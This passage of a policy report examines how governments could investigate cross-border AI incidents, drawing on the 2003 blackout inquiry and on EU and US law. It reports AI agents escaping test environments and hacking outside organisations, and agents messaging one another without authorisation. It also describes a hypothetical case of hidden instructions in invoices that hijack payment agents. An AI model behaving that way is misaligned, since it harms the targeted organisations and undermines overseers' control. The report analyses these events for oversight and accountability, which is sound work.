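| Actions | What the system did, in what order, and whether it worked around restrictions | An intruder may have deleted or altered entries |
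| Model version and settings | Whether the system matched the one its developer released | A match does not exclude tampering before release |
| Access logs | Whose account gave the instructions or changed the system | A thief with stolen credentials looks like their owner |
| Training history | Where the training data came from and who changed it | Harmful data can look harmless |

If the prompts contain a request for the harm and the model matches the released version, the cause is probably misuse, and the access logs may show whether the account's owner or a thief made the request. If nobody asked for the harm and the model differs from the released version, investigators should suspect tampering or a faulty update. If nobody asked for the harm and the model matches, they need the training history to look for earlier tampering and the record of actions to look for error. They can establish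 uninstructed conduct mostly by excluding the other causes, so a gap in any of the records weakens that finding. The security group could reach its conclusion without reading the companies' logs, partly because it had evidence of tree contact with power lines and a reproducible software fault, but an AI inquiry may have little besides logs.

Sidhu and colleagues would add records of changes to the system's task and permissions, and of who approved them. At Binance, these records could show who had granted the broad deployment permission and why. They also describe several obstacles. Keeping users' conversations raises privacy concerns. Investigators may not be able to trace what happened through the memory systems of AI agents, especially when several agents work together. The signs of an incident may also be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the developers who build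 products on someone else's model, so no single organisation sees them all.

Investigators still need interviews even when they have logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents. But people report only what they feel safe reporting. Segal pointed out that to report that a job interview was a trap, an employee must admit to having looked for another job on a company laptop. He had no information that this had delayed anything at Binance. He advised companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who come forward. The Dutch rules on statements to safety investigators address a similar fear, but they apply only once an investigation has begun, and by then an intruder may have had weeks to remove the evidence.

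## Who could investigate a cross-border AI incident today?

After an air crash, Annex 13 determines which country must open the inquiry and which others may join. As of December 2026, there is no equivalent for AI incidents. Some laws require developers to report them and some authorities can demand evidence, but these laws and powers cover different companies and different harms.

A duty to report is much weaker than a power to investigate, because a report contains only what the company knows and chooses to write. In 2003 FirstEnergy could have met a reporting duty by stating that its alarms had stopped, but engineers needed about eight weeks to find out why.

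| Body | Who must report incidents to it | Can it compel evidence? | Can it share evidence abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Providers of the most advanced models | Yes, including access to models | Yes, with regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement |
| National authorities in the EU | Providers of high-risk AI systems, mostly from December 2027 | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
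| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers of frontier models | No, though the state's attorney general can subpoena records | The law names only state and federal recipients |
| US, UK and Canadian AI institutes | Nobody | No | Only by agreement |
| UK, Canadian and Australian privacy regulators | Organisations that suffer serious breaches of personal data | Yes | Yes, under agreements between regulators |

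Many countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### Europe's two reporting duties

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning very capable models that could significantly affect public health, safety or rights, must report serious incidents to the European Commission, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing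 AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. If an American model failed inside a European company's product, the incident could therefore involve both the AI Office and a national authority.

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. But an amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules that define many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty will probably have little effect before then, because few companies will have a high-risk system to report on. The amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments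 Enter Into Force*.

Both duties depend on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which generally requires that harm has already happened. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, object that the phrase "serious and irreversible" is too strict for infrastructure. It would not cover a telephone network whose service slowly worsened as an AI model's performance drifted. It might not cover a repeat of the 2003 blackout either, since the power came back within days. Deaths or serious damage to property would still count, but the developer would have to learn of them.

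The AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission lists them as requesting information, requesting access to a model to evaluate it, requiring a company to reduce risks, fining it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The AI Act covers companies that put models on the European market from abroad, so the AI Office can demand evidence from a developer in California, a power the Task Force never had in Canada. The list doesn't include searching premises or questioning staff, so the AI Office will probably rely mainly on what companies hand over.

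### The AI Office's first test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The Commission first responded publicly on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that it could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

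According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers should show how far the incidents spread. To find out why the agents broke out, investigators would also need the prompts, the record of the agents' actions and probably the models themselves.

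By early December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported that one could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Task Force took 97 days to publish its interim report, while the AI Office was still reading replies more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI Office gained its powers only in August and has to consider whether the companies broke the law.

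The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. If they are right, European investigators may have no power under the Act over a model that does harm before its release, even if the victims are in Europe.

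The AI Office may also have too few people. About 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety before its powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Dutch Safety Board needed almost 250 people for MH17 alone. The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

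The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that protects it. This could make a joint inquiry possible, but the governments would have to agree on the arrangement first. In 2025 the Iberian investigators were still negotiating over data weeks after the blackout.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

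- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changing or copying them without permission, if this causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The summer breaches show how narrow these categories are. When an agent hacks a company without physically hurting anyone, the incident does not count as loss of control. It might count as deception, but that category excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring it out. Gomez and colleagues identify the deception clause as the only trigger in either the California law or the AI Act that can currently be met without confirmed harm.

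Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the law, but the emergency office has no investigators of its own for such incidents.

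California law lets the state pass reports to the federal government, the governor, the legislature and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. If an AI model from California caused harm in Toronto, Canadian officials would probably have to ask Washington or the company for details.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Lawmakers replaced this with California's definition, which makes compliance easier for companies but means the two states will miss the same incidents. Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

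### Institutes that test models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have the technical skills to investigate a cross-border AI incident. Their governments set them up to test models and study risks. None began with legal power to demand evidence, so they have depended on developers' cooperation.

All three belong to an international network of similar institutes, formed in 2024, whose members have tested models together and compared methods. That experience would help in re-running a model after an incident. But the network is a forum for cooperating on measurement. Its members have no duty to open an inquiry when another member asks, and they do not share a store of evidence.

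The institutes would be in much the same position as the Task Force was in Canada. A developer would have good reason to give them access if it believed its product had been attacked, but it might give them less if it suspected its own mistake, and the institutes could do little about that.

### Joint investigations by privacy regulators

Privacy regulators already investigate companies across borders. In July 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and its Australian counterpart opened a joint investigation into Clearview AI, an American company that had copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet for police forces to search. Each regulator acted under its own country's law, the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 or Australia's Privacy Act 1988. An agreement between the two offices and a wider arrangement among privacy regulators allowed them to work together.

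The Australian and British regulators investigated Clearview together but made separate decisions. In October 2021, after 15 months, the Australian regulator found that Clearview had broken the law and ordered it to stop collecting Australians' images and destroy those it held. In May 2022, the British regulator fined the company about £7.5 million.

Enforcing these decisions was harder. Clearview appealed the British regulator's decision, and in October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. A higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator two years later, more than five years after the investigation began. Australia's regulator decided in August 2024 not to spend more resources pursuing Clearview.

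The inquiry into 23andMe, an American genetic testing company, was quicker. The British regulator and Canada's privacy commissioner opened it in June 2024 and published the results on 17 June 2025. The case was a data breach that did not involve AI. Hackers had used passwords stolen from other websites to log in to customers' accounts and reached data on almost seven million people. The regulators found that the company's login checks were too weak and that it had missed signs of the attack.

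The British privacy regulator fined 23andMe £2.31 million, while the Canadian privacy commissioner had no power to fine it. But both could demand evidence under their own laws, so neither had to depend entirely on the other. In the 2003 outage investigation, the US and Canadian sides had unequal powers to get evidence, which matter more to an investigation than the power to fine.

The regulators took the attack as given and investigated whether the company had protected its customers, without trying to catch the hackers. This approach would work for an AI incident with an obvious attacker, but not for one in which investigators can't yet tell whether a person, a fault or the model's own conduct was responsible. Privacy law also applies only when personal data is involved, so these regulators couldn't investigate an agent that shut down a power station without touching anyone's data.

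### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the shooter's use of ChatGPT became an issue between Canada and OpenAI.

Gomez and colleagues describe what appears to be this case. They write that OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the attacker before the attack, and that the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, then called the company's representatives to Ottawa. Such a meeting doesn't oblige a company to answer the minister's questions.

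The case shows that a company in one country can hold information that people in another urgently need, while the authorities there don't know there is anything to ask for. It is weaker evidence of a US–Canada gap in access to evidence than it may seem, because the complaint is that OpenAI did not volunteer a warning, not that it refused a demand for records. Canadian police can also request records held in the United States through a legal assistance treaty, though this can be slow.

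### When should other countries be told?

The criteria for an international response that Gomez and colleagues tested on ten incidents consist of eight questions:

1. Was AI a cause, and how certain is this?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that officials should assess them together?
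5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The third question triggers escalation even without harm, following the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. If breaking out of a test counts as losing control, the breaches of summer 2026 would have met this criterion immediately, but California's law would probably not have required a report.

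The ten incidents fell into three groups:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: coordinate internationally | Chinese-linked espionage using Claude Code; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian-linked propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert: share information or offer help | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
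| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot in India; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a future school shooter |

The results are reasonable on the whole, but the test is not strong. It covered only ten incidents, the same people wrote and applied the criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. There is also no agreed list of right answers to compare the results with.

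The team rejected the last discarded case under the first criterion because AI had not caused the shooting and was only a possible means of detecting the danger. The case still plainly raised a question between two countries, which shows a limit of the criteria. In the coding agent case, officials would not have known which developer to approach, or in which country, because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

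The team deliberately left out intent, arguing that officials can rarely determine it at the start and don't need to know it to decide whether to call for help. Countries must report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. This approach would have suited the 2003 blackout, when the two governments set up the Task Force before they knew whether anyone had attacked the grid. Intent still matters once an inquiry begins, as NERC recognises in its procedure.

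Psychological harm to chatbot users occurs constantly in many countries, so it would always meet criteria based on international spread. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers measure such harms continuously and report any abnormal rise, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. That requires agreed definitions and years of comparable data, which developers do not yet have.

### Proposals for permanent bodies

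A permanent investigation board would remove the need to assemble a team after each incident. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the US board that investigates air accidents. The main argument for a permanent board is that independent specialists could study failures across companies and publish lessons that a developer might prefer to keep private.

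The United States has tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Joe Biden ordered created in 2021 with members from government and industry. In 2024 the board severely criticised Microsoft after Chinese hackers broke into officials' email, although it could not establish how they had obtained a crucial digital key. The board could not compel evidence, so it depended on companies' cooperation. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were examining another Chinese hacking campaign.

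This suggests that an AI board would need a legal basis, both to obtain evidence and to survive a change of government. Even then, there are reasonable objections. Many industries that use AI already have investigators, and a board might duplicate their work. Most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them, so a board that relied on them would face the old complaint about investigators judging themselves. A national board would also have no automatic right to evidence abroad.

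Canada wants an international Technology Stability Board. On 3 December, AI minister Solomon told reporters that governments needed to set one up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney has also proposed that countries share lessons from AI incidents (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). Canada's official account of Carney's November meeting with Xi Jinping mentioned closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable.

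The new board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That body coordinates national financial regulators but can't compel them. If the new board followed the same model, it could agree on common reporting forms or arrange for regulators to work together, but national authorities would still have to obtain the evidence.

Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact", announced on 30 November, would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain hopes to negotiate it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Disclosure would help countries learn of incidents sooner. But unless the compact also settles who leads an inquiry and what companies must hand over, it will leave open much the same questions that the Task Force wanted governments to settle before a blackout.

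American participation matters most for any of these plans, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. In September, Canada was one of 20 countries that called at the United Nations for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Uuk reports that the EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections will make agreement easier, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects it to take time.

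## How would the 2003 arrangement cope with a cross-border AI incident?

A hypothetical case can help show which parts of the 2003 design would suit an AI incident. Other companies use an American developer's model to build agents that pay bills. The agents read invoices, look up each supplier's bank account and send the money. Three payment companies, in Ontario, New York and Ireland, use these agents. On day 0, the agents at all three start sending some payments to the wrong accounts, and this continues for 30 hours until the companies switch them off. A previously unknown group then claims responsibility online.

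At first nobody knows the cause. The group may have hidden instructions in the invoices, a recent model update may have contained a fault, or the agents may have taken a harmful shortcut that nobody asked for.

### Who convenes the inquiry?

The American, Canadian and Irish leaders could set up a task force as fast as Bush and Chrétien did, because the 2003 body needed no new law. But they would first have to know that the three failures were connected. A blackout is obvious within minutes, whereas each payment company might suspect an isolated clerical error or fraud.

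The breaches of summer 2026 suggest that linking an intrusion to the AI system behind it could take days. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it blamed the intrusion on an autonomous AI system but did not know whose it was. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. One of its teams had seen some of the agents' earlier misconduct in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the victims noticed those breaches at the time.

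In the invented case, the developer would be best placed to see that the same model was behind all three failures. Relying on the developer to report this would be a weak basis for an inquiry. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see nearly all the early signs of most AI incidents but have the least incentive to report them.

Even if the leaders acted on the first day, the agents might still be misrouting payments. The 2003 cascade was over in minutes, so the Task Force never had to investigate a failure that was still happening.

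More organizations would want seats. Indiana had a seat in the electric group because MISO was based there. By the same logic, the developer's home state and the EU's AI Office would each get one.

### Who preserves the records?

In 2003, interviewers started work on day 5, and NERC asked for logs on days 8 and 12. Similar delays would be too long for the payment agents, because the companies would want to get money moving again within hours. They might restart the agents, clear their memories or switch to another model, and any of these steps could destroy evidence.

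In July, OpenAI's security team accidentally erased evidence when it rebuilt an internal server where the company's agents had been leaving one another messages without permission. The company then resumed testing before it understood what the agents had been doing. Clearance crews in Ohio probably also destroyed evidence when they took away pieces of the trees.

A single store of evidence would still be valuable because no company would have all of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Here the developer would hold most of the documentation, the payment companies would hold most of the logs, and the banks would know where the money went.

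The law may not require companies to keep enough records. The EU's AI Act requires them to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that it does not specifically require records of an agent's tool use, memory changes or delegated tasks. They add that six months may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually. They also expect the clocks on the many computers involved to be inconsistent, a problem the 2003 investigators also faced.

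In an AI incident, the United States might lack compulsory powers that its foreign partner has. In 2003 the American side had such powers and the Canadian side did not, but they covered energy information and would not reach an AI developer's records. The EU's AI Office can demand those records, so Washington might have to ask for documents that Brussels could order an American company to produce. American states have some power of their own. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but only about five weeks after the company disclosed its role.

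### What does each group do?

The electric group's method would carry over well to the technical group that took its place. Suppose an AI agent in Ontario pays C$40,000 into a stranger's account. The investigators find the wrong account number in the agent's memory and ask whether the payment would have gone astray without it. It would not have, so they ask where the number came from. If it came from hidden text in an invoice, they need to find out who wrote the text. If it appears in nothing the agent read, they need to find out why the model produced it.

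The security group could test the claim of responsibility early by checking whether the unknown group, unlike whoever wrote the al-Qaeda communiqué, can give the wording of a hidden instruction or the number of an account that received money. The accounts could also help investigators distinguish theft from a fault. Theft is likely if the accounts all opened the week before, while a fault is more likely if they belong to unconnected people who are puzzled to find money in them, though a group that only wanted to cause disruption might choose such accounts too.

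Bank regulators in each country could check their own institutions and publish their own findings, as the nuclear group did. But nobody in the 2003 arrangement would be responsible for explaining the model's behavior, such as why an agent had invented an account number and then recorded the number as checked.

### What does the public hear, and when?

| Day | 2003 | The invented case on the same timetable |
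|---|---|---|
| 1 | The leaders announce the Task Force | A similar announcement, possibly while agents are still misrouting payments |
| 29 | A timeline that assigns no causes or blame | A timeline of the misrouted payments, which could expose a false claim that gets the times wrong |
| 97 | The interim report gives the main causes and finds no sign of an attack | The first official explanation, perhaps of a model that the developer has already replaced |

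The most useful statement on day 1 would identify the model, describe what other companies should look for, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether there was an attack. Bush's early denial of terrorism turned out to be right, but a leader who ruled out an attack that early here would be guessing about events that even the developer did not understand.

Investigators can publish a full account sooner than the 2003 task force, which released its interim report 97 days after the blackout. OpenAI issued its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after disclosing its role, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report the same day. But OpenAI was investigating its own systems and did not need three governments to agree.

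Findings published quickly also need correcting. Anthropic published its account of three breaches nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's review had missed a batch of records, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. The records showed a fourth breach, from January.

### Who signs the finding?

The Task Force's members voted unanimously for the interim findings. Three governments and the European Commission could do the same, which would make it harder for any of them to blame another country's companies later.

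Agreement would be harder to reach, though. The Commission could fine the developer, so the developer's lawyers would contest the report's wording. The American members would be judging one of their own country's companies, as they did with FirstEnergy, but a leading AI developer may matter far more to the US government than an Ohio utility did. If every signatory has a veto, the report will probably be vague wherever they disagree.

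Annex 13 lets a country that participates in an air accident investigation have its disagreement published, and that rule would work better for a cross-border AI incident. The signatories could also state separately how confident they are in their findings on the technical cause, whether there was an attack, and how the model behaved.

### The case for the 2003 design

The shared record is the best argument for the design. In July 2026 Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence. They then investigated together, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and Hugging Face's chief executive praised the collaboration. This suggests that companies will sometimes pool evidence without being ordered to. The three payment companies and the developer might be less willing to share, since they would soon be arguing over who should repay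 the missing money, which is a good reason for governments to run the shared record.

The security team would also save a lot of work by following the engineers' causal chain. Three payment companies may have tens of thousands of suppliers, and any invoice could contain a hidden instruction. If the engineers find that every misrouted payment involved the same supplier, the security team can start there. If the payments have only the model's latest update in common, the team can start with the people who had access to the update. As in 2003, though, the team could overlook any cause that the engineers missed.

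A single public finding would help counter the claim if it is false. Customers may trust three governments more than a developer with an obvious interest in blaming hackers, or in denying that hackers could get in. But the 2003 finding did not end the stories about the Blaster worm and Chinese hackers, partly because the security group published little of the evidence about the alarm software. The governments would therefore need to publish the engineers' tests with any joint finding.

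### The case against it

The improvised Task Force managed without legal powers in Canada largely because the failure began in Ohio. An inquiry into the payment agents could not count on similar luck, because the developer, the payment companies and any attacker might all be in different countries.

The 2003 inquiry also relied on industry experts. NERC thanked more than 100 volunteers, and those it named included employees of Pacific Gas & Electric and the Bonneville Power Administration, whose western grids had no part in the blackout. Power engineers from elsewhere could read FirstEnergy's relay records because all grids obey the same physics. An engineer from a rival AI company would know how language models work in general but not how the developer under investigation had trained its model, and the rival might profit from a harsh finding.

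Time is the most serious problem. The Ohio lines could not fail again in the same way until someone had restored the grid, but a model may still be running in thousands of other companies when the first three switch it off. If those companies' agents made a million payments a day and the fault affected one in 10,000, they would misroute 100 payments a day, or 9,700 by day 97. The 2003 repairs were slower still. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, NERC ordered FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM on day 180 to correct their failings by 30 June 2004, day 321.

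But a developer can contain an incident before anyone knows its cause. OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible for the July breach and delayed some of its training while it was still working out what had happened. The developer in the invented case could withdraw its update on day 1, and the investigators could still spend three months finding the cause. Although the time a joint inquiry takes is a strong reason not to rely on it to stop the harm, it is a much weaker argument against holding one.

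### Would it work between rivals?

The United States and Canada trusted each other before the blackout. The Security Working Group included two officials from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and one from the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, alongside the FBI.

Suppose the developer is Chinese and the payments are misdirected in New York and Shanghai. American investigators would want the developer's training records, and Chinese investigators would want American bank data. Each government might suspect that the other's spies had invented the unknown group. A joint security group would be close to useless, because neither side would show the other how it got its intelligence.

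There is some interest in joint inquiries on the Chinese side:

- World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a project led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, proposes standard ways of sharing information, joint investigations and joint collection of evidence.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) calls for shared records of incidents, cross-border safety notices and procedures for investigations.
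- The index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* includes joint investigations, joint safety notices and multinational exercises among the things it measures.

These publications show that researchers in China can openly propose such cooperation. They are weak evidence that Beijing would open a Chinese developer's records to Americans, or that Washington would reciprocate. The World Internet Conference report also criticises "technological blockades" and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. The United States has rejected any push there to regulate AI, so the two governments would have to settle on a forum before they could agree to an inquiry.

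The engineers could do part of their work without much trust. Russia took part in the MH17 safety investigation while under suspicion, because that inquiry did not assign guilt. Similarly, Chinese and American engineers could exchange the times of the failures, the version of the model and a description of the fault. Each side could test a warning on its own agents instead of relying on the other's account. If the developer had released the model's weights publicly, as many Chinese companies do, the Americans could also re-run the model themselves, though they would still lack its training history.

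The two sides could also exchange hashes of their logs on day 1. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and an altered file produces a different hash. If one side later handed over a log, the other could check that nobody had edited it since day 1, but not that it was accurate in the first place.

The rivals would have to give up the shared store of raw evidence, the joint search for an attacker and the single finding on intent. They would be left with two parallel inquiries and a channel for warnings. This is much less than the Task Force had, but it could still stop the same fault from spreading.

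### What would have to change?

Governments could agree in advance on orders to preserve records. When an authority in one country declared an incident, the developer and the companies using its model would have to copy the agents' logs, memories, settings and model version before repairing anything. Authorities in the other countries would issue matching orders under their own laws, so governments would not have to negotiate over jurisdiction during the investigation. The Task Force's proposal for a standing framework included naming the agencies that would issue such orders.

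Privacy and security are good reasons to object. Payment agents' records would reveal who pays whom, and a store of them would attract thieves. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned of data leaks and attacks on the reporting systems. Governments could reduce the danger by leaving the copies with the companies and collecting only what investigators request. A company under suspicion would be holding evidence against itself, so it should at least have to give investigators hashes of the files immediately.

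The inquiry would also need a separate group to investigate the model's conduct. This group would re-run the model, examine its training history and ask whether the agents had worked around restrictions or given false reports. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach, it found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind it. Investigators who read only the logs from July would probably have missed this.

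A separate group would be a problem because conduct and engineering overlap. Both groups would read the same logs, and they might argue over whether a false account number was a mistake or a shortcut. A finding about conduct could also let the developer blame the model, as if it were an employee who had disobeyed. It would probably be better to put the team inside the technical group, require it to publish its own answer, and hold the developer responsible for the model whatever the answer is.

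Early safety notices have the strongest supporting evidence. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review about 141,000 test runs, in which it found its first three breaches. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to do the same. In the invented case, a notice could go out within a day, naming the model and the symptoms without assigning blame.

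Some notices will be wrong and lead companies to pause agents that were working properly. Suppose a pause costs a company $1 million and a repeat of the failure would cost $50 million. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a repeat is above 2%, so a notice can be useful even when it is probably mistaken. But companies that have paused for nothing several times may ignore the next warning. They may also fear being sued over payments delayed by a pause. The Task Force addressed a similar fear when it recommended that operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines be protected from liability and retaliation. Payment companies could have the same protection. Attackers could also learn from a detailed notice how to cause the failure, so the public version might have to leave out the method.

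Finally, the people who write the findings should have no ties to the developer. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months but suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The prospect of outside scrutiny can also help, as it did when Anthropic found the missing batch.

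Such experts are scarce, and they depend on the developer for access. Critics of the outside inquiry at OpenAI complained that the investigators could not run the model behind most of the activity. Government institutes are sometimes involved in the incident themselves. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. The institute would therefore have been a poor choice to lead an inquiry into that incident.

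Excluding the developer's engineers altogether would probably do more harm than good, because they know the system best. GE's own engineers found the defect in the alarm software GE had sold to FirstEnergy. The developer's staff could run tests and answer questions, while outsiders chose the tests, watched them and wrote the conclusions.
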